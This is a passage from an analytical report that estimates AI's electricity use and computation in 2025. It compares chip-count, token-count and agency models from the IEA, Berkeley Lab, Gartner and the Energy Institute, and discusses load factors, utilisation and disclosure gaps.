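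Short messages use little power in total. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If each user sent ten messages a day at 0.6 Wh per message, the messages would draw 250 MW on average, a quarter of the capacity of Amazon's campus in New Carlisle.

At the full-server rate, all providers' combined 5 billion tokens per second would draw between 0.3 GW (short prompts) and 0.8 GW (128,000-token prompts). If Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh covers a reply of about 500 tokens, each output token takes 4.3 joules, and the world's output would draw 2.4 GW at Epoch AI's input-to-output ratio of 8,000:1,000, or 0.8 GW at 25,000:1,000. The AI chips running at the end of 2025 probably drew about 10 GW of IT power, or 13 GW with average cooling and losses. Processing the published token volume therefore accounts for between 2% and 18% of AI electricity. The upper end includes some development energy,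 so the share for answering users alone would be smaller.

### Evidence on utilisation

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for how far memory limits a chip's arithmetic. In the simplest case, with one chip and short prompts, the time to write the next token for every user is the longer of two times:

Reading the model from memory = bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth

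Arithmetic = 2 × parameters × number of users ÷ operations per second

Reading the model from memory takes the same time for one user or a hundred, while the arithmetic time grows with each user. The two times are equal when the number of users reaches bytes per parameter × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth). The model's size cancels out. For an H100 working in 8-bit numbers, the break-even point is 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 3.35 × 10¹²), or about 300 users. Below that, utilisation is the number of users divided by 300, so a chip that answers 30 people at once uses 10% of its arithmetic capacity at best. Adding users beyond 300 slows each reply without increasing the chip's total output.

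Providers can make replies faster by splitting the AI model across more chips, but the chips then spend time exchanging results. In Erdil's model, the fastest possible speed takes about three times as much chip time per token as the cheapest setting, so at that speed the chips use at most about a third of their arithmetic capacity.

Real traffic lowers utilisation further, because people send fewer requests at night. If average traffic is half the peak, a fleet sized for the peak is half empty on average unless something else fills it. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). It has also cut customers' quotas at busy times and encouraged them to use its models at quieter ones. In its filing for a share sale, the company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says that demand exceeds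 supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). All this suggests that few of Anthropic's chips stand idle for long, which is good evidence for a high load factor but weak evidence of how many operations the chips perform.

The evidence for training is better but thin. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models, and utilisation among them rose about 1.1-fold a year. Engineers also tune those models' final runs more carefully than other jobs. Experiments use far more compute than final runs, but there are hardly any published measurements of their utilisation.

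The illustration below shows how this affects an estimate of annual computation. The range for final runs is from Denain and Wu. The range for inference is loosely based on their range for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. The other numbers are guesses.

| Kind of work | Assumed share of chip time | Low utilisation | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 10% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
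| Experiments | 45% | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Inference | 45% | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Weighted average | | 5% | 12% | 24% |

Utilisation is the largest unknown in converting capacity to annual computation, because its average varies almost fivefold. The estimate of chips sold is probably right to within 20%, and assuming a deployment lag of two quarters instead of one changes the number of chips running by about a third. Number formats add to the uncertainty, because 16-bit work counts for only half as much on the H100e scale.

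### The split between research and serving

No company publishes how it divides its chips among training, experiments and inference, so researchers estimate the split from spending. The split is reasonably clear for two developers.

| Company and period | Compute spending | Serving users | Research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about a quarter | about three-quarters |
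| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | about 40% | about 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | at most 34% | at least 66% |

Epoch AI inferred the even split at OpenAI in 2025 from reported figures. For Anthropic in 2025, it cites a report in *The Information* that the company spent $4.1 billion on training, which leaves about $2.7 billion for everything else. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's filing. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill, down from 44% a year earlier, and free access accounted for up to another 7%.

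OpenAI moved towards serving users and Anthropic moved away from it, so a single trend for the industry would be hard to defend. Anthropic's share for serving users fell even though its revenue grew 14-fold, because the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold. Tom's Hardware notes that a chip shortage, as well as better efficiency, may have held that cost down. The split could change again quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half.

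The accounting categories also don't match the types of computation. Anthropic's research figure includes its own staff's use of Claude, which is inference. Reinforcement learning and the generation of artificial training data consist largely of a model writing text, so they also run at the low utilisation of inference, though they count as research in the accounts. Inference's share of the world's operations is therefore higher than the share of money spent on serving users.

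The spending shares allow a rough check on utilisation. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 11% of the world's running compute and used half of it to serve users. Anthropic had about 7% and used 40% of it that way. Together, they used about 8% of the world's running compute to serve users, and that share had a peak of roughly 2.7 × 10²¹ operations per second. If every provider's tokens had taken as many operations per token as Kimi K2.6 does, serving them all would have taken 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about a sixth of that peak. Google and others served many of those tokens on other chips, so the true utilisation would be lower than a sixth if the models were the size of Kimi K2.6, and higher if they were several times larger.

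## Official estimates of data centre electricity use

Estimates based on chip or token counts start with AI, whereas energy agencies first estimate the electricity used by all the world's data centres, including those that run email, banking and video streaming, and then estimate AI's share. Governments and newspapers quote these totals more than any others, but most are modelled, because few countries collect meter readings for data centres as a group.

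### The International Energy Agency's model

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, published *Energy and AI* in April 2025 and an update in April 2026. The IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) describes how it estimates data centre electricity use. The IEA first estimates the stock of servers and other IT equipment in the world's data centres, based mainly on server shipments. It then estimates how heavily owners use this equipment, calculates the electricity the equipment uses, and adds the electricity used by cooling and other supporting equipment.

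The IEA gets its figures for the stock of equipment and how the equipment runs from the market research firm IDC. It also uses scientific papers and other outside data for utilisation rates. In this model, utilisation determines how much power a server draws, so it serves as the load factor.

The datafile for the IEA's 2026 update, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, gives installed capacity, load factor, PUE and electricity consumption for the world and its regions. Electricity consumption is the product of the other three and the 8,760 hours in a year.

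If the world had 80 GW of installed IT capacity running at a load factor of 50% with an average PUE of 1.4, data centres would use about 490 TWh a year, close to the IEA's total for 2025. At a load factor of 55%, they would use about 540 TWh. An error of five percentage points in the load factor therefore changes the total by about 50 TWh, as much as the IEA estimates AI-focused data centres added to electricity use in 2025.

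The PUE of 1.4 fits the breakdown in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the 2025 report. Servers take around 60% of the electricity in modern data centres, storage about 5% and network equipment up to 5%. IT equipment therefore takes at most about 70%, which implies an average PUE of at least 1.4. Cooling takes about 7% of the total in efficient hyperscale sites and more than 30% in the least efficient data centres that companies run for themselves.

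### Totals for recent years

The IEA estimates that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the executive summary of the IEA's 2026 update, puts the 2025 total at 485 TWh, a 17% increase that was in line with the agency's projections. This is weaker confirmation of the projections than metered data would provide, because the 2025 figure is also a model estimate.

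The United States, China and Europe accounted for more than four-fifths of the 2024 total, according to an extract from the 2025 report reprinted by REGlobal.

| Region, 2024 | Data centre electricity | Share of the region's electricity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 180 TWh | over 4% |
| China | about 100 TWh | 1.1% |
| Europe | about 70 TWh | slightly under 2% |
| Japan | under 20 TWh | about 2% |
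| India | about 9 TWh | about 0.5% |
| World | about 415 TWh | 1.5% |

China's figure is the least certain of the large figures because the IEA reports substantial gaps in the data. The table is also a poor guide to where AI runs, because China used about a quarter of the world's data centre electricity but has received only about a tenth of the AI compute supplied since 2022.

Older IEA figures are not directly comparable with newer ones because the agency has changed what it counts. Its *Electricity 2024* report gave about 460 TWh for 2022, as quoted by barnoldlaw (2024) in *Data Centres and Energy*, but that included cryptocurrency mining, which the later figures leave out. The lower figure of 415 TWh for 2024 therefore does not show a fall in data centre electricity use. In 2023, data centres alone used about 360 TWh and cryptocurrency mining used around 125 TWh.

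Estimates of past electricity use are uncertain even when their scope stays the same. In February 2025, more than two years after the end of 2022, the IEA estimated data centres' share of global electricity that year at 0.9% to 1.3%. The top of that range is 44% above the bottom.

### Separating AI from other computing

The IEA's 2025 report divided data centre electricity use by type of equipment. One category was "accelerated" servers, which have GPUs or similar chips, and the IEA attributes the growth in their electricity use mainly to AI. The 2026 update instead divides the total by type of building and reports on "AI-focused" data centres.

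AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh of electricity in 2025 and other data centres used 330 TWh, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Our World in Data describes AI data centres as dedicated facilities for running AI models, but warns that the distinction isn't always clear. In the trade press, Jones (2026) reports in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* that the IEA expects AI-focused use to triple to 465 TWh by 2030, which also implies 155 TWh in 2025.

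Since AI-focused use grew by about 50% in 2025, it must have been about 103 TWh in 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | about 103 TWh | 155 TWh | 50% |
| Other data centres | about 312 TWh | 330 TWh | 6% |
| All data centres | 415 TWh | 485 TWh | 17% |
| AI-focused share | 25% | 32% | |

AI-focused sites therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in data centre electricity use in 2025, but less than a third of the total.

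The older division gives a smaller number for AI. The IEA's 2025 report projected that accelerated servers would use 30% more electricity each year from 2024 to 2030 and account for almost half of the total increase of 530 TWh. Growing by 30% a year for six years multiplies electricity use by 4.8, so the increase is 3.8 times the starting value. If the increase is about 250 TWh, accelerated servers used about 65 TWh in 2024.

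The 65 TWh figure is well below 103 TWh mostly because it covers only the servers. Adding 14% for the network and multiplying by an average PUE of 1.3 brings it to about 96 TWh. The ordinary servers and storage in AI-focused buildings could easily account for the rest. The IEA therefore offers two reasonable figures for "AI's electricity use", one more than 50% higher than the other, and the choice depends on whether the question is about AI servers alone or whole AI-focused data centres.

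Dividing data centre electricity use by building type both overcounts and undercounts AI. It counts the ordinary computers in an AI-focused data centre as AI, and it misses AI chips elsewhere, such as a few racks of GPUs in a general cloud data centre. Dividing by server type includes those racks, but it also counts as AI the GPUs that simulate the weather or produce film effects.

The IEA's figure is higher than the chip counts suggest. Using 155 TWh in a year means drawing 17.7 GW on average, but the AI chips running at the end of 2025 probably drew about 13 GW including cooling, and fewer were running earlier in the year.

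The IEA's growth rate for AI-focused electricity use, on the other hand, is low. Use grew by only half, while the rated power of all AI chips sold roughly doubled during 2025. The IEA's own satellite tracking also found that the capacity of "AI factories", data centres designed specifically for AI, more than tripled in 18 months, or about doubled every year. The IEA's category may contain many older sites that hardly grew, and new buildings take time to fill with working chips. The 2024 estimate may also have been too high, which would explain both the high level and the slow growth.

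### Berkeley Lab's estimate for the United States

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has estimated the electricity use of American data centres several times. Its latest major report, from December 2024, put the total at 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, up from 58 TWh in 2014. Much like the IEA, the laboratory estimates the number of servers of each type from shipments, multiplies by the average power each type draws in operation, and adds storage, networks and cooling.

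Berkeley Lab found that GPU servers for AI in the United States used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. The 2023 figure is nearly a quarter of all US data centre electricity use, and it excludes the electricity used to cool the servers.

Berkeley Lab and the IEA agree fairly well on total US data centre electricity use. If Berkeley Lab's 2023 estimate of 176 TWh grew by 12% in 2024, the IEA's long-run rate for the United States, it would reach about 197 TWh. The IEA's 2024 figure is about 9% lower. Their estimates for AI differ more. The United States received around 60% of AI compute in those years, and 60% of the IEA's 65 TWh for accelerated servers in 2024 is about 39 TWh. Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2023 was already higher than that, so its estimate of AI's electricity use is about a year ahead of the IEA's.

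The agreement on the total would also be more reassuring if the methods were independent. The IEA's presentation cites Berkeley Lab's 2016 report and later papers by researchers who worked with the laboratory. A mistake in the shared approach, such as an outdated assumption about how much power a typical server draws, would probably shift both results in the same direction.

### A much higher total

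The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, included data centres in its annual statistical review for the first time in 2026, using estimates from the analytics company S&P Global. The review's estimate for 2025 is 788 TWh, about 60% more than the IEA's. Its estimate for the United States is nearly 313 TWh, according to McCarthy's *Data centers use more power in the US than in any other*. The IEA's US estimate for 2024 was 180 TWh, which would have risen to about 210 TWh in 2025 if American use had grown as fast as the world's.

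Our World in Data found that the Energy Institute's global series includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably uses 150 to 200 TWh a year. That explains between half and two-thirds of the gap between this series and the IEA's. Without mining, the Energy Institute's total would be roughly 590 to 640 TWh, still 21 to 32% above the IEA's.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the method. S&P Global starts from the installed capacity of data centres and assumes what share of it they use, so its results are sensitive to that assumption. The IEA tries to estimate the equipment's electricity use more directly. Neither publishes enough detail for an outsider to find exactly where their estimates diverge.

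The two series differ much less on growth than on total electricity use. The Energy Institute's total rose from 411 TWh in 2020 to 788 TWh in 2025, about 14% a year. The IEA's rose from about 270 to 485 TWh, about 12% a year. No one has published an estimate of AI's share of the Energy Institute's total to compare with the IEA's 155 TWh for AI.

### What meters record

Ireland is the clearest case of measurement at national level. Its Central Statistics Office publishes the metered electricity consumption of the country's data centres, which use more than 20% of its electricity. In Virginia, the US state with the greatest concentration of data centres, they use more than a quarter, but that figure is an estimate by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, notes that some projections now put Virginia's share as high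 as 40%, but that these are less certain.

Meter readings don't depend on assumptions about shipments, load factors or PUE, so researchers can use them to check a model's estimate of total data centre electricity use in a single country. But a site's meter doesn't separate the electricity used by AI servers from that used by other servers, so the readings can't confirm the model's estimate for AI.

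Grid meters also don't record electricity that a data centre generates for itself. Using satellite tracking, the IEA found that about a fifth of on-site gas power projects at American data centres had begun clearing land or building. As these plants open, utility sales will account for a shrinking share of the electricity AI uses.

Figures from grid operators, by contrast, can overstate electricity use when they count approved connections, which reflect plans more than actual consumption. Data centres often request a larger connection than they need at first and then add servers over several years, so the IEA warns that their actual peak load is often uncertain.

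The European Union requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report their energy use each year to a European database. The first reports were due in September 2024. Five hundred kilowatts is enough for only about 43 H100 servers and their network, so the threshold leaves out very few sites that do serious AI work. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

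Reporting was incomplete in the first round, so the database can't yet replace a model of European consumption. Operators also don't have to report AI separately from other computing. Europe uses slightly more than 15% of the world's data centre electricity, so even a complete European total would leave most of the global figure to be estimated.

The US Energy Information Administration collects data on electricity sales from utilities by broad classes of customer, such as homes, businesses and factories. Most data centres fall into the commercial class, along with shops and offices. Fast growth in a state's commercial sales can suggest that data centres are expanding there, but it doesn't show how much electricity they use. In early 2024 the agency tried to survey cryptocurrency miners, whose large, steady demand resembles that of a data centre, but dropped the survey after the industry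 sued.

### The dispute over disclosure

The people who build these models are among the strongest critics of the data behind them. Eric Masanet, Nuoa Lei and Jonathan Koomey, who all worked on Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, published an article in *Joule* that year titled *To better understand AI's growing energy use, analysts need a data revolution*. In its presentation, the IEA defends models built up from equipment as the best option of the past two decades, but adds that AI has made the gaps in their data "more yawning". The 2026 update again calls for more systematic disclosure from technology companies.

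Large operators' current sustainability reports are of limited use because they give averages such as PUE, water use and the share of renewable electricity, but usually not detailed consumption data. Companies need to know how much electricity their facilities use to calculate PUE, so most of the missing data already exist, but operators are unwilling to release them site by site.

Companies have a commercial reason to withhold power figures, because competitors could use them to estimate how many chips a company has, as Epoch AI did with OpenAI's year-end figures. Much of the best information has instead come from disclosures to investors, such as SpaceX's description of its Memphis clusters before it sold shares to the public. Companies make these disclosures when they need money, so the information arrives irregularly and covers some developers far better than others.

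The agencies are open to the same criticism. The IEA's central inputs come from a commercial data provider, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation from the beginning. The datafile with the 2026 update lets readers check the load factors and PUEs for each region, but not the underlying server counts.

Annual meter readings from the 99 sites in Epoch AI's satellite database may improve official estimates enough to make full disclosure by every operator unnecessary. These sites probably hold nearly half of the world's AI compute, and most were built mainly for AI. The readings would show how much power large AI data centres use relative to their capacity. That would reduce uncertainty about the load factor, the input that most easily changes the IEA's total, and avoid having to separate AI from other work in mixed buildings.

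### Is AI's electricity use overstated?

Sceptics of concern about AI's electricity use point to its small share of the total. Our World in Data calculates that the 155 TWh was about 0.5% of the world's electricity generation in 2025 and 0.1 to 0.2% of its primary energy, which also includes the fuel burned in cars, boilers and factories. Global electricity demand grew by about 3%, or roughly 930 TWh, in 2025. Data centres added 70 TWh, about 8% of that growth, and AI-focused sites accounted for about 6%.

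Earlier fears of runaway growth also turned out to be exaggerated. They arose after American data centres almost doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005. Growth slowed sharply from about 2007, even though demand for online services kept growing quickly, because companies moved their work to larger, more efficient data centres and the hardware improved. Worldwide, data centre electricity use grew by only 3% a year between 2005 and 2015.

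But that precedent has been weakening for years. Data centre electricity use grew by an average of 10% a year between 2015 and 2024, accelerating sharply from around 2017, and the IEA attributes part of this growth to AI. Demand from new kinds of work grew faster than efficiency improved. The same may be happening within AI. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. Agents, video generation and long reasoning can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer.

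A second reply is that a 0.5% share of the world's electricity is an average over many grids with hardly any AI data centres and a few with a great many. This average is of little help to a utility that has to supply a new gigawatt site. Data centres use about 5% of the electricity in the United States, and AI-focused ones probably use about 2%. Nearly half of the country's data centre capacity is in five regional clusters. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, shows that 19 of the 21 large American AI sites under construction are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

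Ordinary chatbot use accounts for little of the IEA's 155 TWh. Ritchie, who also wrote the Our World in Data article, calculates that 10 billion text queries a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would use 3.65 TWh a year, or about 2% of the total. How companies use the other 98% is, in her view, an unsolved puzzle. She does not take the gap as evidence that the total is wrong, because the IEA bases its estimate on server shipments and power draw, not a count of queries. She suspects that much of the rest goes to AI that people use without noticing, such as search summaries, advertising, translation and the ranking of social media posts.

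Research probably explains more of the gap than that suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent half or more of their compute budgets on research and training in 2025, so answering users probably didn't take most of the electricity, at least for the large developers. Our World in Data infers that inference dominates AI's energy demand, partly because training Grok 4 took only about 0.31 TWh, or 0.2% of the 155 TWh, but a final training run is a small part of the work that goes into a model. The comparison with queries also can't confirm the 155 TWh figure, since a total 50 TWh lower would be about as hard to explain.

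## The year 2025 computed by every route

A count of chips is a firmer test of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres reportedly used in 2025 than counts of chatbot queries, which can neither confirm nor rule out that figure. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load. Running that way for a whole year, they would use about 263 TWh, more than half of the 485 TWh that the IEA estimates for all the world's data centres, but actual use was much lower.

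### Electricity from the chips up

| Step | Average power | Electricity in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold by the end of 2025, at full load all year | 30 GW | 263 TWh |
| Leave out chips not yet running | 24 GW | 210 TWh |
| Use the average for the year instead of December's level | 16.6 GW | 146 TWh |
| Apply a load factor of 60% | 10.0 GW | 87 TWh |
| Use average cooling and losses instead of peak | 9.2 GW | 81 TWh |

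The first correction assumes that chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, so those sold in the last three months of 2025 weren't yet drawing power. The second allows for growth during the year. The rated power of the running chips rose about 2.2-fold, from roughly 11 GW in January to 24 GW in December, and averaged about 16.6 GW if it grew at a constant percentage rate. The 60% load factor comes from the power that H100 servers drew in tests and a guess about how much of the time they are busy. The last step replaces a peak PUE of 1.4 with an average of 1.3.

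Nvidia's shipment figures support the chip count behind this calculation, although they differ from Epoch AI's estimates for each chip type. At 1,453 W of IT power per Hopper and 2,090 W per Blackwell, the chips that Nvidia says it shipped outside China by October 2025 would need 12.1 GW, and those in Epoch AI's sales model would need 11.6 GW. The totals are only about 4% apart because the differences for the two chip types nearly cancel.

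### Why other estimates for AI are higher or lower

| Estimate for 2025 | Electricity | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | 155 TWh | Whole AI-focused data centres |
| Gartner | 93 TWh | AI-optimised servers, without cooling |
| Chip count | 81 TWh | AI chips, their servers and network, cooling |
| Bizo | 38 TWh | Generative AI on Nvidia chips, with cooling |

The IEA's figure is higher than the 146 TWh that the chips in Epoch AI's database could have used at full load all year, assuming a one-quarter deployment lag, so a higher load factor can't close the gap by itself. Raising the average PUE to 1.4 increases the 81 TWh estimate to 87 TWh, and adding 10% for missing chips increases it to 96 TWh. A load factor of 70% then brings it to 112 TWh, and halving the deployment lag brings it to 125 TWh. Even with all four changes, the estimate is 30 TWh below the IEA's figure.

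The rest must come from the IEA counting different things or from an overestimate. AI-focused buildings also contain ordinary servers and storage, which the chip count leaves out unless they are part of the AI servers. No one has published how much electricity this other equipment uses, so how much each explanation contributes is unknown.

Gartner (2025), a research company, estimated that AI-optimised servers used 93 TWh in 2025, out of 448 TWh for all data centres. Gartner (2026) gave almost the same total, 447 TWh. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* shows that Gartner lists cooling separately. Gartner's 2026 figures and growth rates imply that cooling used about 159 TWh in 2025 and conventional servers about 193 TWh. Together with AI servers, these account for nearly all of the 447 TWh.

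If AI servers took a proportional share of the cooling, their total would be about 145 TWh, close to the IEA's figure. With a PUE of 1.3, which suits newer AI sites better, it would be about 121 TWh.

The chip count gives about 55 TWh for servers alone. The same servers would use about 91 TWh if they ran at full rated power all year, almost exactly Gartner's figure. Gartner's figure may be higher because it assumes too much power per server. Bizo warned in 2025 that some models overstate the average power of AI hardware, which rarely stays near its rated power.

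The other possibility is that analysts who track server shipments count more AI hardware. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), Berkeley Lab's update of its 2024 study, uses data from the market research firm IDC that show just over seven million AI chips shipped in 2024, 73% of them GPUs. That is about five million GPUs for the United States in one year, more than the four million Hoppers that Nvidia says it shipped to all countries except China by October 2025. Many of IDC's GPUs must therefore be smaller chips or other brands, or its count is too high. IDC also supplies the IEA's equipment figures, so either explanation could account for part of that gap too.

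There is some evidence that shipment data have been too high. Berkeley Lab's new estimate for all US data centres in 2024 is 192 TWh, at the low end of the range in its earlier study. Smith and colleagues attribute the change mainly to lower reported GPU shipments for 2023 and 2024, and to new assumptions about how much power servers use for inference.

Uptime's 38 TWh is lower mostly because it covers only generative AI on Nvidia chips. Those chips make up about 64% of the rated power, so counting only them reduces the 81 TWh to 52. The remaining difference would disappear if work outside generative AI used about a quarter of those chips' electricity, or if the load factor were 44% instead of 60%. Nvidia's results had again beaten expectations by the time Uptime Institute published *Gen AI power consumption set to double in 2026* (2025), so 38 TWh is probably a little low even for what it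 covers.

### Idle servers

The load factor depends heavily on how servers behave between requests. Smith and colleagues calculate the average power of a server as follows:

Average power = operating power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

"Utilisation" here roughly means the share of time a server is active. They assume 80% for training and about 17% for inference in 2025, with the inference figure rising gradually to 20% by 2030. Weighting these by training's share of AI server power, which was about 35% in 2024, gives an average of about 39%. If active servers draw 80% of their rated power, as the Brookhaven tests suggest, and idle ones draw 20%, the load factor is only about 43%.

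Applying that load factor and Berkeley Lab's PUE of 1.145 for AI sites to the same chips gives 51 TWh instead of 81. The least certain input to this lower figure is idle power, assumed to be 20% of a server's rating. Some industry experts told Berkeley Lab that idle AI servers might draw as much as 50%, because operators keep them ready to answer quickly. A hardware architect at a chip manufacturer supported the 20% figure but couldn't say how customers configure the machines. If idle servers drew 50%, the load factor would be about 62%, close to the one in the first table.

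The 17% for inference also looks low for developers who are short of chips and fill quiet hours with training. A load factor of 60% therefore still seems a reasonable central value for 2025, though given the Berkeley figures it is more likely to be too high than too low.

### The year's computation

The number of operations depends on the same running chips. With a one-quarter lag, the running stock grew from about 5 million H100e at the start of 2025 to 16 million at the end, and averaged about 9.5 million. An H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the average stock could perform at most about 1.9 × 10²² per second. Running at that rate all year, it would have performed 5.9 × 10²⁹ operations.

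| Utilisation | Operations in 2025 | Multiple of Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 × 10²⁸ | 60 |
| 12% | 7 × 10²⁸ | 140 |
| 24% | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 280 |

AI computation in 2025 was therefore probably between 3 × 10²⁸ and 1.4 × 10²⁹ operations. Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, was between 0.4% and 1.7% of the total.

The last column of the table needs a correction because estimates of training runs count operations in any number format, while the capacity figure assumes 8-bit numbers. Many runs use 16-bit numbers for much of the work. If Grok 4's operations were all 16-bit, they took as much chip time as 10²⁷ 8-bit operations, and the world's chips did the equivalent of about 70 such runs in 2025 instead of 140. xAI hasn't published the mix of formats, so the true multiple could be anywhere from about 70 to 140.

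Electricity use provides a rough check. Grok 4's training run performed about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour, based on the 0.31 TWh that Our World in Data cites. If all AI work in 2025 had been equally efficient, 81 TWh would have powered 1.3 × 10²⁹ operations, near the top of the range. The real total was probably lower because experiments and inference use the chips less efficiently, although chips newer than the Hoppers at Colossus 1 would raise it.

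Token counts, which leave out research and recommendations, give a much smaller estimate. If all providers together processed 5 billion tokens per second for a year on a model like Kimi K2.6, they would need about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations, half the low end of the range. But that rate is from 2026, and token volumes had grown about tenfold in a year, so the 2025 count was far lower.

Using Berkeley Lab's weighted utilisation of 39% in the calculation gives 2.3 × 10²⁹ operations, above the top of the range. Smith and colleagues define utilisation as computational intensity relative to the maximum, but they count active training as about 100%, even though a chip in a well-run training job performs perhaps a third of its peak operations. Their figure is suited to estimating electricity use but would overstate the number of operations.

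### Which uncertainties matter most

The table varies one factor at a time and keeps the others at their central values. It lists the factors in order of how much they change either answer.

| Uncertain factor | Range | Electricity (central value 81 TWh) | Operations (central value 7 × 10²⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 5–24% | no direct effect | 3–14 × 10²⁸ |
| Number format | all 16-bit to all 8-bit | no direct effect | 3.5–7 × 10²⁸ |
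| Load factor | 45–70% | 61–95 TWh | no direct effect |
| Chips sold | 20% fewer to 20% more | 65–97 TWh | 5.7–8.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Deployment lag | two quarters to half a quarter | 64–90 TWh | 5.5–8 × 10²⁸ |
| Network and management machines | add 0–35% to server power | 71–96 TWh | no effect |
| Average PUE | 1.15–1.4 | 72–87 TWh | no effect |

Uncertainty about utilisation affects the computation estimate more than all other uncertainties combined, so better sales data would hardly narrow the range. No single factor dominates the electricity estimate, and the three largest each change it by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. If the errors are unrelated, combining them gives ranges of roughly 50 to 110 TWh for electricity and 2 × 10²⁸ to 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations for computation.

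Published ranges for the load factor are consistent with its place in the table. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) puts a giant data centre's average power use at 50 to 80% of capacity, depending on cooling, how much of the floor holds working equipment and how busy that equipment is. Capacity here means the power the building can supply, so this percentage can be higher than average use as a share of the servers' rated power.

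Smith and colleagues ran a similar exercise for all US data centres in 2030. Raising the idle power and utilisation of inference servers increased their total by 21%, the largest effect of any single change. Cutting shipments of AI chips by 15% lowered the total by 11%, and assuming that chips last four years instead of five lowered it by 9%. As in the table above, the operating assumptions mattered more than the equipment count. Combining the extremes changed the total by −20% to +30%, a narrower range than the one here. Their total includes conventional servers, which they don't vary, and they hold PUE and the power of fully active servers fixed.

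### How earlier estimates compare

Estimates of data centre electricity use varied widely before the AI boom. Kamiya and Coroamă (2025), in *Data Centre Energy Use*, reviewed the models that produced the published figures. According to IEA 4E, the intergovernmental energy-efficiency programme behind the review, estimates and projections for 2020 ranged from less than 200 TWh to 1,200 TWh. The range for 2025 is much narrower, from Gartner's 447 TWh to the Energy Institute's 788 TWh, which includes cryptocurrency mining.

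Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* describes a review he co-wrote of 258 estimates of data center energy use from 46 publications between 2007 and 2021. The review found credible global models from only two research groups. One estimated 205 TWh for 2018 and the other 350 to 500 TWh for 2021. These results are hard to reconcile because both could be right only if energy use had grown by at least 20% a year between 2018 and 2021, after almost no growth from 2010 to 2018.

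Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025) had a similar problem with later figures in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*. The IEA's early estimate for 2022 was about 50% above a peer-reviewed estimate for 2020. They couldn't tell whether the difference reflected real growth, because the IEA hadn't explained how it made its estimate. They make the same criticism of estimates from Bloomberg, Goldman Sachs and Brownridge, an investment research firm.

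Koomey, who led that study, warns in *New report out today* of a common tendency, documented for decades, to overestimate computing's energy use. This tendency is a reason to take the lower chip-based figure seriously, though Nvidia, which benefits from low estimates, paid for the 2025 study.

Berkeley Lab's model puts US data centre electricity use at about 234 TWh in 2025, 22% more than in 2024. The Energy Institute's figure is nearly 313 TWh. Grama (2025), writing for S&P Global, which supplies the Energy Institute's data, gives more than 386 TWh for North America in a low-end scenario. Both higher figures include cryptocurrency mining, and Grama's also covers a larger area.

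### Routes that share their inputs

Agreement between two estimates means little if both depend on the same data. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes the IEA's 2025 model as an extension of Berkeley Lab's method to the whole world. The overlap with the chip count is less obvious. According to Smith and colleagues, analysts who track shipments rely partly on dividing estimated total revenue from AI chips by average selling prices. Epoch AI does the same for Nvidia, so if both used prices that were too high, both would count too few chips. The analysts also use data from chip factories and memory suppliers, so their estimates are partly independent of Epoch AI's.

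Company disclosures are partly independent, since neither Nvidia's chip counts nor OpenAI's power figures rely on price estimates. OpenAI's capacity averaged about 1.1 GW in 2025 if it grew at a steady rate between the year-end figures that Epoch AI reports. At a load factor of 60% and a PUE of 1.3, the company used about 7.7 TWh.

Dividing that by OpenAI's 11% share of the world's running compute gives a world total of 70 TWh. This does not independently confirm the 81 TWh, because the 11% comes from Epoch AI's chip count, and an error in the count would change the share and therefore the 70 TWh.

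Site counts are partly independent too, but they have the same problem once someone converts them into a share of the world total. Epoch AI uses its own sales figures to calculate the share its satellite database covers, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* calculated its list's share from chip production and sales estimates. Dividing either list's total by its share would reproduce the sales total.

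## Forecasts of compute and electricity demand

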